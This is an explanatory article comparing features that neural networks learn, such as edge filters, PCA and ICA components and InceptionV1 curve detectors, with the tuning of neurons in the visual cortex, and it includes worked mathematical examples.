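# Features that neural networks learn without being designed to, and their counterparts in the brain

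## Learned features and neural tuning

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers that govern those calculations. Engineers supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers little by little until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down what the steps in between should compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

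Researchers who look inside trained networks find intermediate steps they recognise, some of which resemble the responses of cells in animal brains. Networks that classify images develop filters for edges, many of which are similar to the Gabor filters (stripes that fade towards the border) that physiologists use to describe neurons in the visual cortex. Networks that process sound develop filters for particular frequency bands, as the auditory system does. Some networks that track their own position develop units that are active at regularly spaced locations, like the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation.

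### A small image classifier

Take a network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. These feed 100 units. A unit is a single number that the network computes from its input: it multiplies each brightness value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. For unit *j*, with pixel values *x*, weights *w* and constant *b*:

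h_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j)

Units that process the same input in parallel form a layer. The 100 units here form a hidden layer, so called because it is neither input nor output. Ten output units, one for each digit, then compute weighted sums of the 100 hidden values, and a last step converts the ten sums into probabilities that add to 1. The network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, and the weights among them start random.

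Training needs a measure of error, called the training objective. For a classifier this is usually the average of −ln *p* over the training pictures, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. The value of −ln *p* is 0.36 when *p* is 0.7 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. At each step, gradient descent calculates how the objective would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the objective. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the objective and η for the size of the step.

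Back-propagation, the standard way to compute these slopes in a network with hidden layers, passes the output errors backwards through the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* that hidden units trained this way "come to represent important features of the task domain".

The formula for a single slope shows how little guidance the hidden units get. For one picture, and for the weight from pixel *i* to a hidden unit *j* that is active, the slope is

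x_i × Σ_k v_kj (p_k − y_k)

Here v_kj is the weight from the hidden unit to output *k*, p_k is the probability the network assigns to digit *k*, and y_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. The expression contains a brightness value, some outgoing weights and the output errors, which include the label. It has no term for an edge, loop or stroke. If a hidden unit becomes an edge detector, it is because weights of that shape reduced the errors at the output.

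### Features in one unit and features across several

The 100 values that the hidden units take for one picture are the layer's representation of that picture. In a brain area, the representation is the pattern of activity across the neurons that the experimenter records. A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes, such as the closed loop that distinguishes a 0 from a 1. Researchers have no shared formal definition of "feature", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things the word refers to. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the network's behaviour accordingly.

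Tuning is how the response of a unit or neuron varies with one property of the stimulus. A unit that responds most to upright strokes, and less as they tilt, is tuned to orientation.

In the simplest arrangement each feature has a unit to itself. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016, inspecting text-processing networks by hand, found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many units respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection, and then a feature may lie along a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of activity across units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) expresses the activity of a layer as a sum of such directions:

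a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

where φ₁ is the direction that belongs to feature 1 and f₁(x) is the strength of that feature in input *x*. This is a working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

Suppose a layer with two units encodes how striped and how round an object is, and each unit can take positive or negative values. The direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for roundness is (0.8, −0.6).

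| Image | Stripes | Roundness | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, not round | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Round, not striped | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Striped and slightly round | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Unit 1 has the value 2.4 for both the striped image and the round one, so its value alone can't distinguish them. The layer as a whole still holds all the information. Multiplying unit 1 by 0.6 and unit 2 by 0.8 and adding the results gives the exact stripe strengths, 4, 0 and 3. This operation is a projection onto the stripe direction. It is exact here because the two features' directions are at right angles. When directions overlap, each projection also includes some of the other feature.

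*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, onto which the activity for a furry animal would have a large projection. But it warns against always treating the size of the projection as the amount of the property in the input.

In a large network, what a researcher finds can depend on whether they study individual units or directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, took a random set of feature directions and compared each one with the individual unit that matched it best. The paper found almost no resemblance in meaning within these pairs, judging by eye. It covered only one model, and its features came from a program built to search for directions. Still, a list of what each unit responds to would have missed most of these features.

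### What designers fix and what they leave open

Learning features "without explicit design" still involves some design. Simon and colleagues characterise a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and people choose all four.

Convolution, the usual architecture for images, shows how much such a choice determines. In the digit classifier above, every hidden unit had its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer instead uses a small filter, say 5 by 5 pixels, and computes one unit for each place where the filter fits on the picture. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 576 such places, and all 576 units share the same 25 weights. The designer has therefore decided that the first step is local and that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting everywhere. The pattern itself comes from training, which starts with 25 random weights and may turn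 them into a detector for an edge, a blob or something without a name.

Designers can go further and choose the pattern. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) restricted the filters in some layers to Gabor functions, so that training could adjust only the functions' parameters, and used each filter in several orientations. The network therefore did not discover the edge filters in those layers for itself. The paper compared a Gabor version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the ordinary version, whose filters could take any shape. The filters of both versions included blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes. The comparison was visual, without a numerical measure of similarity.

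The other choices act less directly. Training on only grey digits does nothing to favour a colour filter. The output format also matters, because a network that names the digit must distinguish a 3 from a 5, while one that reports only "odd" or "even" need not. Designers sometimes add a penalty on activity to the objective, such as a small multiple of the sum of all the hidden values. This favours solutions in which few units are active for any one picture, but it does not specify which units respond to which pictures. A feature can therefore be absent from the code and the objective and still depend a good deal on the designer's choices, so every claim of spontaneous emergence must account for them.

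### How physiologists measure a neuron's tuning

Physiologists cannot read a neuron's weights directly, so they infer what it responds to by showing an animal many stimuli while recording from the cell. The result depends on which stimuli they try. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first used circular light and dark spots, and the neurons they recorded in the cat's visual cortex stayed silent. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they were several hours into a recording in 1958 when they inserted a slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. The cell was responding to the straight shadow of the slide's edge.

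In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) lowered a fine tungsten electrode into the striate cortex of each of 24 lightly anaesthetised cats. The striate cortex is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They recorded from several hundred cells and based their findings on 45, which they studied for two to nine hours each.

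They first located each neuron's receptive field, the area of the retina where light could change the neuron's firing. They shone a small spot of light, often one degree of visual angle across, at one place after another and noted where it raised or lowered the firing rate. In the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye, these excitatory and inhibitory regions form a disc with a ring around it. In the cortex, the regions lay side by side, and usually one or both were elongated.

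One neuron with this layout responded weakly to a one-degree spot in the middle of its receptive field and not at all to an eight-degree spot that covered the whole field. It responded strongly to an upright slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees long. It did not respond when the slit was horizontal, but as the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. Hubel and Wiesel explained that the cell adds up the excitation and inhibition from the parts of the field that are lit. An upright slit fills the long excitatory region and avoids the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal one lights a little of the excitatory region and more of the flanks.

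A convolutional unit with a suitable filter behaves the same way. For example, each row of a 5 by 5 filter could have the weights −1, −1, 4, −1, −1, with a lit pixel counting as 1 and a dark one as 0. The unit's 5 by 5 patch of input is its receptive field. A single lit pixel in the centre gives a sum of 4, a fully lit square gives 0, and an upright line through the centre gives 20. If the line leans slightly, with its top pixel moved one step left and its bottom pixel one step right, the sum falls to 10. A diagonal or horizontal line gives 0. The unit's orientation tuning is this change in response with the angle of the line.

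The 1959 experiments already showed limits to this likeness. Some neurons ignored stationary spots and responded only to movement, and one responded to a slit moving up and to the right but not to the same slit moving back. A fixed weighted sum over a still picture cannot reproduce this selectivity for movement. Hubel and Wiesel also cautioned that 45 cells were a small sample and that their electrodes may have missed small cells and cells that are silent at rest. Artificial networks avoid this sampling problem because, as Simon and colleagues point out, experimenters can record every weight and activity. The 1959 paper nonetheless became a model for later work on vision, and *A celebration of the 50th anniversary* (Robertson, 2009) credits it with leading to the pair's Nobel Prize in 1981.

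### Three meanings of "analogue in the brain"

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how closely networks and brains correspond. They also cite work in which the apparent convergence of different networks on the same representations depended heavily on how similarity was measured. Part of the difficulty is that an "analogue in the brain" can mean similar tuning in single cells, similar geometry across a whole population, or success in predicting recorded responses.

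A unit in a network and a neuron have similar tuning if their responses rise and fall together as an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus. The filter above and the neuron that preferred upright slits are an example.

Geometry describes the responses of a whole population. To compare it, the experimenter presents the same stimuli to the network and the animal, and measures in each how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli are. The geometry is similar if the pairs that are close together in the network are also close together in the brain. This can happen without any match between single cells. For example, a brain area might have one neuron for stripes and one for roundness. The striped image from the table produces the activity (4, 0) and the round one (0, 3), which are 5 apart. In the two-unit layer, the same images produce (2.4, 3.2) and (2.4, −1.8), which are also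 5 apart. All the other distances match too, although neither unit is tuned like either neuron.

To test prediction, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each recorded neuron's responses to some of the stimuli, then check the fit on the rest. In the imaginary brain area, 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2 predicts the stripe neuron without error. Prediction can also succeed where the geometry differs. If the network encoded roundness ten times as strongly, the distance between the striped and the round image would grow from 5 to about 30, but a weighted sum with smaller weights would still predict both neurons perfectly. A high prediction score is therefore evidence that the layer contains the information in an accessible form, but weak evidence that any one unit behaves like the neuron.

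## What PCA and ICA find, and why their results can be derived

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) also produce features that nobody designs. Each method takes data, such as small patches cut from photographs, and returns a set of weight patterns. Each pattern turns any new patch into one number, as a unit does. Unlike with the digit classifier, mathematicians can derive the patterns from the data's statistics and prove when no other answer is possible. The two methods are therefore a useful standard for judging whether a learned feature has been completely explained.

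### PCA and the covariance matrix

Suppose that every variable in the data *x* has an average of zero. PCA looks for weights *w* such that the weighted sum y = w·x varies as much as possible from one example to the next. Larger weights would always give a larger variance, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The variance of *y* is

wᵀCw = Σ_i Σ_j w_i C_ij w_j

where C is the covariance matrix, whose entry C_ij is the average product of variables *i* and *j*. At the maximum, no small turn of *w* can raise the variance, and this requires

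Cw = λw

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches by some factor λ without turning it, and λ is its eigenvalue. Here λ equals the variance of *y*, so the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the greatest variance among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

If two pixels have variances 5 and 2 and an average product of 2, C has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Multiplying C by (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is six times (2, 1), and multiplying C by (1, −2) gives (1, −2) again. The eigenvalues are therefore 6 and 1, and the components, scaled to length 1, are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first component accounts for 6 of the total variance of 7. In a direction at an angle θ to it, the variance is 6cos²θ + sin²θ, which falls steadily from 6 to 1 as θ grows from 0 to 90 degrees, so no other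 direction has as much variance.

If both eigenvalues were 3, the same formula would give a variance of 3 at every angle, and any two directions at right angles would be valid principal components. A component is unique, up to a reversal of sign, only when its eigenvalue differs from all the others. Equal eigenvalues are common for images, so their components are often not unique.

Simple networks can compute PCA. In 1982 Erkki Oja published a learning rule for a single linear unit, one without the step that replaces negative totals with zero. After each example the weights change by

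Δw = ηy(x − yw)

The term ηyx strengthens the weights from inputs that are active together with the output, as the psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested for connections between neurons. The term −ηy²w stops the weights from growing without limit. The average change over the data is η(Cw − (wᵀCw)w), which is zero when *w* is an eigenvector of length 1. In the two-pixel example, a unit that starts at (1, 0) has an average change of η(0, 2), so its weights begin to turn towards (0.89, 0.45). The average change is also zero at (0.45, −0.89), but any slight disturbance there grows, so in practice the weights end at the first component.

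In 1989, Terence Sanger extended the rule to several units. Each unit learns from what is left of the input after the contributions of earlier units are subtracted, so the second unit learns the second component, the third unit learns the third, and so on. When the eigenvalues differ, one can calculate the network's final weights, except for their signs, before training starts.

### Why PCA of photographs gives waves

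In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field applied Sanger's rule to 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes. The 64 components are broad or fine ripples that extend across the whole patch, and the vast majority don't resemble any known receptive field in the cortex.

Across a large collection of photographs, the correlation between the brightness of two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, and hardly at all on where the pair is in the picture. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, point out that when this is true, sine waves are always a valid set of principal components.

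A ring of four pixels illustrates this. Suppose every pixel has variance 4, neighbouring pixels have an average product of 2, and opposite pixels have an average product of 1. The first row of the covariance matrix is then (4, 2, 1, 2), and each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front.

| Pattern around the ring | Pattern times covariance matrix | Eigenvalue |
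|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (9, 9, 9, 9) | 9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −3, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 3, 0, −3) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 |

These eigenvectors are a constant, two waves that go up and down once around the ring, and a wave that does so twice. Other numbers in place of 4, 2 and 1 would change the eigenvalues but leave the waves as they are. For a ring of any size, let c(d) be the covariance between pixels *d* places apart. Multiplying the matrix by a wave cos(kp), where *p* is the position and the wave fits the ring a whole number of times, gives

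Σ_d c(d) cos(k(p + d)) = cos(kp) Σ_d c(d) cos(kd)

The sine terms cancel because c(d) is the same to the left and to the right. This leaves the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector.

Any mix of the two waves with eigenvalue 3 is an equally good component. Their sum, (1, 1, −1, −1), is the same wave moved half a pixel along. PCA therefore determines how wide the ripples are but not where their crests fall. A square patch has borders and doesn't close on itself like a ring, so the components of real patches are only approximately waves. The broadest waves come first because, as Simoncelli and Olshausen describe, the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency.

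This derivation does not involve edges. Olshausen and Field confirmed this with artificial images that had the same amount of each frequency as natural ones but randomly shifted crests. These images look like clouds of noise, yet their principal components looked identical to those of the photographs. An edge consists of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place, and the covariance matrix contains no information about that alignment.

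A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), shows what pairwise statistics miss. Olshausen and Field took a picture of squiggly lines, collected the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and synthesised a new picture with similar statistics. The new picture contained no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 by 3 blocks of pixels, short oriented strokes reappeared. A method for finding edges therefore has to use more than pairwise averages.

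### ICA and the remaining rotation

The values of different principal components are uncorrelated, meaning that their average product is zero. This is weaker than independence, in which knowing one value gives no information about another. In an example from *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), a pair of variables takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their average product is zero, but if one variable is 1, the other must be 0.

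ICA assumes that the data arose from independent sources *s*, which an unknown matrix A mixed together:

x = As

In the standard illustration, two people speak in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records its own weighted sum of the voices. The task is to recover both the weights A and the voices *s* from the recordings. The scale and sign of each source cannot be recovered, because doubling a source and halving its column of A, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the recordings unchanged. The order of the sources is also arbitrary.

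Hyvärinen and Oja take two sources distributed uniformly between −√3 and √3, so each has variance 1. They mix them as x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. The possible values of (s₁, s₂) fill a square, and the mixed values fill a parallelogram whose sides point along (2, 2) and (3, 1), the columns of the mixing matrix A. The covariance matrix of the mixed values has rows (13, 7) and (7, 5), and its first eigenvector, (0.87, 0.50), points between those two directions, so PCA doesn't find the sides.

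PCA does solve part of the problem. Dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, a step called whitening, gives uncorrelated variables with variance 1. In the example, this turns the parallelogram back into a square, though usually a tilted one. A has four unknown numbers, and the covariance matrix gives three equations (from its entries 13, 7 and 5), so one unknown remains, the angle of the tilt. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, A has 20,736 unknowns and the covariance matrix gives 10,440 equations. The remaining 10,296 unknowns describe a rotation in 144 dimensions.

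When the sources are uniform, the angle can be found from the corners of the square. If both sources follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the whitened data form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. This cloud looks the same however it is rotated, so no amount of data can reveal the angle.

Kurtosis turns the contrast into numbers. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable, and positive for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. Now look at the whitened data along a direction at angle θ to the first source. The value there is cos θ times s₁ plus sin θ times s₂, and its kurtosis is

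−1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The kurtosis is −1.2 at 0 degrees, −0.75 at 30, −0.6 at 45 and −1.2 again at 90. The mixtures are closer to Gaussian than the sources are, as sums of independent variables usually are. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by turning the axis until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. A full circle contains four such directions, which correspond to s₁, s₂ and the same two with their signs reversed. For two Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so it cannot be used to find them.

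Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the sources are independent, the mixing is linear and invertible, and at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to order and scale. Statisticians call this property identifiability. One Gaussian source is allowed because once the algorithm has found all the others, only one direction at right angles to them is left. With two Gaussian sources, a plane is left, and the data don't determine the sources' directions within it. Comon's result assumes unlimited data that fit the model. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) note in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that for real data an ICA solution may not exist, and that an algorithm may miss one that does.

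### Efficient coding

Fred Attneave proposed in 1954 that vision serves to describe the incoming signal economically, and Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early sensory neurons remove redundancy from it. If several neurons carry the same information, part of their capacity is wasted. In the ideal code of this kind, each neuron's response is independent of the others. ICA, the statistical method for separating voices, is relevant to the brain under this hypothesis because it also seeks independent outputs.

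Simoncelli and Olshausen describe evidence of whitening from an experiment by Dan and colleagues (1996), who recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, in anaesthetised cats. When the experimenters showed the cats natural films, the neurons' output had roughly equal power at all the temporal frequencies measured, as whitening predicts. When they showed random flicker, which already has equal power at all frequencies, the output power rose with frequency, so the neurons did not produce a flat output for every input.

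A whitened photograph still contains obvious lines and contours. On this account, the cortex receives a signal with most of its pairwise redundancy removed, and still has to do something like the rotation that follows whitening in ICA. Simoncelli and Olshausen also say that the efficient coding hypothesis's most serious weakness is that it ignores how neurons are built and what the animal needs to do. It requires information to be represented efficiently without specifying which information is worth representing.

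### Filters from natural images

Olshausen and Field did not demand independence directly. They conjectured that any natural image is a sum of a few patterns from a large stock, and searched for patterns φ that make this possible. If I is the image patch and a_i the strength of pattern *i* in it, their method minimises

Σ_{x,y} [I(x,y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x,y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

where λ now sets the weight of the second term and σ is a scaling constant. The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a charge for activity, and its shape favours sparse codes, in which most strengths are near zero. With S(a) = |a| and σ = 1, for example, the strengths (5, 0) cost 5 and the strengths (3, 4) cost 7, although the squares add up to 25 in both cases. For each patch the method first finds the best strengths, then adjusts the patterns slightly by gradient descent.

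Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They had filtered the photographs to even out the frequencies and remove the very highest. They started 192 patterns at random values and trained them on about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the patterns became localised, oriented and selective for a certain width of stripe.

Olshausen and Field compared these patterns with simple cells, the neurons of the primary visual (or striate) cortex whose receptive fields have the side-by-side regions that Hubel and Wiesel described. The patterns' bandwidth, the range of stripe widths to which they respond, averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a factor of two), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice for the receptive fields of simple cells. Olshausen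 and Field called these values reasonably similar.

Nothing in the objective specifies edges, and test cases showed that what the method learns depends on the images it is trained on. It learned single pixels from images made of a few random bright pixels, and gratings that filled the patch from sums of a few gratings. The oriented patterns therefore reflect both the structure of the photographs and the assumption of sparseness.

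Bell and Sejnowski reached a similar result by looking for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. They took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves, whitened them, and trained a network of 144 linear filters. The network passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the results, which means spreading them as evenly as possible over all combinations of values. For sources whose distributions have sharp peaks and long tails, this leads in practice to an ICA solution. Most of the filters became localised and oriented, and starting from random weights gave qualitatively the same result.

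Their comparison of three sets of filters isolates the role of the rotation. All three make the outputs uncorrelated, so pairwise statistics cannot distinguish them. PCA's filters are waves across the whole patch. ZCA, a symmetrical form of whitening, gives filters that each respond to a single pixel minus its surroundings. ICA's filters are intermediate in size and look like edge detectors. The average kurtosis of the outputs was 3.74 for PCA, 4.5 for ZCA and 10.04 for ICA.

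Seeking independence and seeking sparseness produce the same kind of filters for images because the sources that ICA finds in them are nearly always close to zero and occasionally large. Hyvärinen (2014) writes in *Natural Image Statistics* that "For images, ICA is sparse coding", and defines the objective as minimizing the average absolute output of orthogonal filters on whitened images. The methods are not equivalent in general. Bell and Sejnowski's network has exactly as many filters as pixels, while Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, study codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. Still, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) report in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that oriented filters emerge from a large variety of statistical image models, of which linear ICA is the most economical.

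### How closely the filters match neurons

The early comparisons relied on averages and on looking at pictures of the filters. In 1998 van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared whole distributions in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They photographed 4,212 scenes in woods, open country and towns, and ran ICA many times, typically on 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels. They then compared the filters with published measurements from simple cells of macaque monkeys.

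The distributions of bandwidth, sharpness of orientation tuning, length, and ratio of length to width did not differ significantly (p above 0.18 for each). This is favourable evidence, but the test was less strict than it sounds. The error bars were wide because they included the variation between sets of photographs, and photographs of a waterside with reeds gave visibly different filters from those of a wood. The scale for length was also free, since a pixel has no fixed size on the retina, so the test compared only the shape of the length distribution.

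The ICA filters clearly differed from simple cells in a fifth property, stripe width. Simple cells prefer stripes of many widths, whereas nearly all the filters responded best to stripes close to the finest that the pixels could carry (p below 0.001). Bell and Sejnowski had seen the same excess of fine filters. When they reran their network on Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, it produced patterns at several scales, so part of the discrepancy comes from how researchers prepare the images. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought the model probably also needs movement, because ICA produced many filters for broad stripes in a preliminary analysis of video.

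The pixel grid also affected the filters. ICA produced too many horizontal and vertical ones, and some of the excess remained after van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred direction from the scenes. In the runs on full patches, about 30% of the filters had no orientation and covered only a few pixels. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf excluded these as artefacts, and later avoided them by keeping only the 240 strongest of the 324 principal components.

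Olshausen and Field did not explain the selectivity for direction of movement that Hubel and Wiesel had recorded. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe later work in which van Hateren and Ruderman (1998) applied ICA to blocks of film, 12 by 12 pixels and 12 frames long, and obtained oriented filters that respond most strongly to one direction of movement.

A deeper difficulty is that natural images do not fit the model x = As, because objects hide one another while the model adds its sources together. Schwartz and Simoncelli, in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (2001), examined pairs of oriented filters whose outputs were roughly uncorrelated. When one filter responded strongly, positively or negatively, the other's output varied more widely. The same held for natural sounds, from which such methods derive frequency filters, but not for random noise. The dependence appeared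 even between filters optimised for independence, and no linear operation can remove it.

Dividing each filter's squared output by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared outputs removes much of the statistical dependence that remains between filters after ICA. This nonlinear step also reproduces several ways in which neurons in the visual cortex suppress one another. The dependence that ICA leaves makes its results harder to interpret, because Comon's theorem guarantees recovery of the true sources only if independent sources exist and mix linearly. Applied to photographs, ICA finds the most nearly independent linear features, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that images are made of them.

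### What makes the derivations possible

Even with these gaps, researchers can say why the filters of PCA and ICA look as they do, and where the explanation stops. Four properties of the methods allow this:

- The features are linear functions of the input. For a matrix of filters W, the covariance of the outputs is WCWᵀ, whatever else is true of the data. The digit classifier's hidden units replace negative totals with zero, and their covariance then depends on the full distribution of the pictures.
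- There is only one layer, so every filter is itself a picture that one can compare with a receptive field. Several purely linear layers multiply out to a single matrix, and Simon and colleagues count such deep linear networks among the settings in which simple mathematics fully captures learning.
- The objective refers to the features themselves, through their variance, independence or sparseness, as a classifier's does not.
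- The solution is known. PCA's components are the eigenvectors of a matrix. ICA has no such formula and its algorithms must search, but Comon's theorem states what there is to find and when it is unique. That guarantee fails once the mixing may be an arbitrary nonlinear function.

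## Edges, curves and objects in image networks and the visual cortex

An image classifier also learns edge filters in its first layer, although it is trained only to predict labels. Its later layers learn features for curves, textures and objects. Nobody can derive these features from the statistics of photographs, so researchers identify them by experiment, much as physiologists study neurons.

### Edge filters and the Gabor formula

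The same formula describes the receptive field of a simple cell and the typical first-layer filter of an image network. A Gabor function gives each point (x, y) the weight

g(x, y) = A exp(−u²/2σ_u² − v²/2σ_v²) cos(2πfu + φ)

u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

v = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The filter's centre is at (x₀, y₀), and the angle θ sets its orientation, so that *u* measures distance across the stripes and *v* distance along them. The frequency *f* is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. The exponential is the bell-shaped window, and σ_u and σ_v set how far it extends across and along the stripes. A is the overall strength. The phase φ slides the stripes sideways under the window, which changes what the filter detects. With A = 1, σ_u = 2 and *f* = ¼, the weights along the line v = 0 are:

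| u | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0° | 0.14 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.14 |
| φ = 90° | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The filter with phase 0° responds to a thin bright line through its centre, and the one with phase 90° responds to a boundary that is brighter on the left.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in 2012 to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Its first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels, at 55 by 55 positions in the image. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, point out that many of these filters respond only to a limited range of orientations and stripe widths, as many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) do.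 AlexNet also has filters for colour. Its designers had split the network between two graphics cards with few connections between them, and in every run the filters on one card became mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. The designers didn't choose this division, but it depended on how they had wired the network.

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, measured how well Gabor functions fit the filters of a smaller network they trained on greyscale versions of the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs. The layer they examined has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. For the 48 filters that Gabor functions matched best, the correlation between the learned weights and the fitted function averaged 0.926. A correlation of that size means the function accounts for about 86% of the variation in the weights, which is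 a close fit even for a formula with eight adjustable parameters and only 49 weights to match. But the average leaves out the 16 worst-fitting filters, and some filters had complex shapes that were neither Gabor functions nor round blobs.

The design of this network also favoured oriented filters. Bertoni and colleagues put a layer with a single filter in front to imitate the lateral geniculate nucleus. During training, this filter developed a centre and an opposing surround, and the filters after it became sharply tuned to orientation. Without this layer, the network learned a mixture of oriented and round filters.

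Sparse coding and ICA produce similar filters without labels, so edge filters provide little evidence of what learning to classify adds. The middle layers provide more.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in its mixed3b layer and concludes that each detects curves of one orientation, and that together they cover nearly the full circle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the units' preferred radius as about 60 pixels.

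Saying that a unit "detects curves" implies that it responds to the curve itself rather than to something that often accompanies curves, that it responds to many kinds of curves, and that it has no other important function. No single experiment tests all three, so Cammarata and colleagues combined several.

Feature visualisation searches for the image that excites a unit most. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activity. This is similar to training a network by gradient descent, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activity, so the evidence is causal. The images for these ten units always contained curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded differences between the images.

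But the image that excites a unit most may be a poor guide to its weaker responses, so Cammarata and colleagues also looked at photographs. They concentrated on unit 379, which is active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the unit's activity, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. His labels agreed well with the activity. Strong activity went with clear curves and weak activity with imperfect ones, while opposing curves gave the unit its most negative weighted sums.

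Many of the image patches that excite unit 379 most show clocks, so the researchers checked whether it was a clock detector. They multiplied the activity of each unit in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379, which gives each one's exact contribution to unit 379's summed input. When they visualised these contributions, the curves in the pictures stood out as the cause of the unit's response.

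In the photographs, most of the patches labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, because strong activity is so rare. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, and they propose weighting each level of activity by its size as well as its frequency. If nine patches produce an activity of 10 and one produces 200, the single strong response makes up 69% of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output, which leaves 45% from other patches. Visualising the contributions revealed faint curves in many of the patches labelled as unrelated, but this second look lacked the safeguards of the earlier blind labelling.

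For more control over the stimuli, the researchers drew curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The units responded to curves across a wide range of radii, regardless of colour, brightness or whether the shape was filled. They responded partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, and their response to an angle grew as the researchers rounded its corner. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one unit, its activity fell as the activity of the unit for the next orientation rose.

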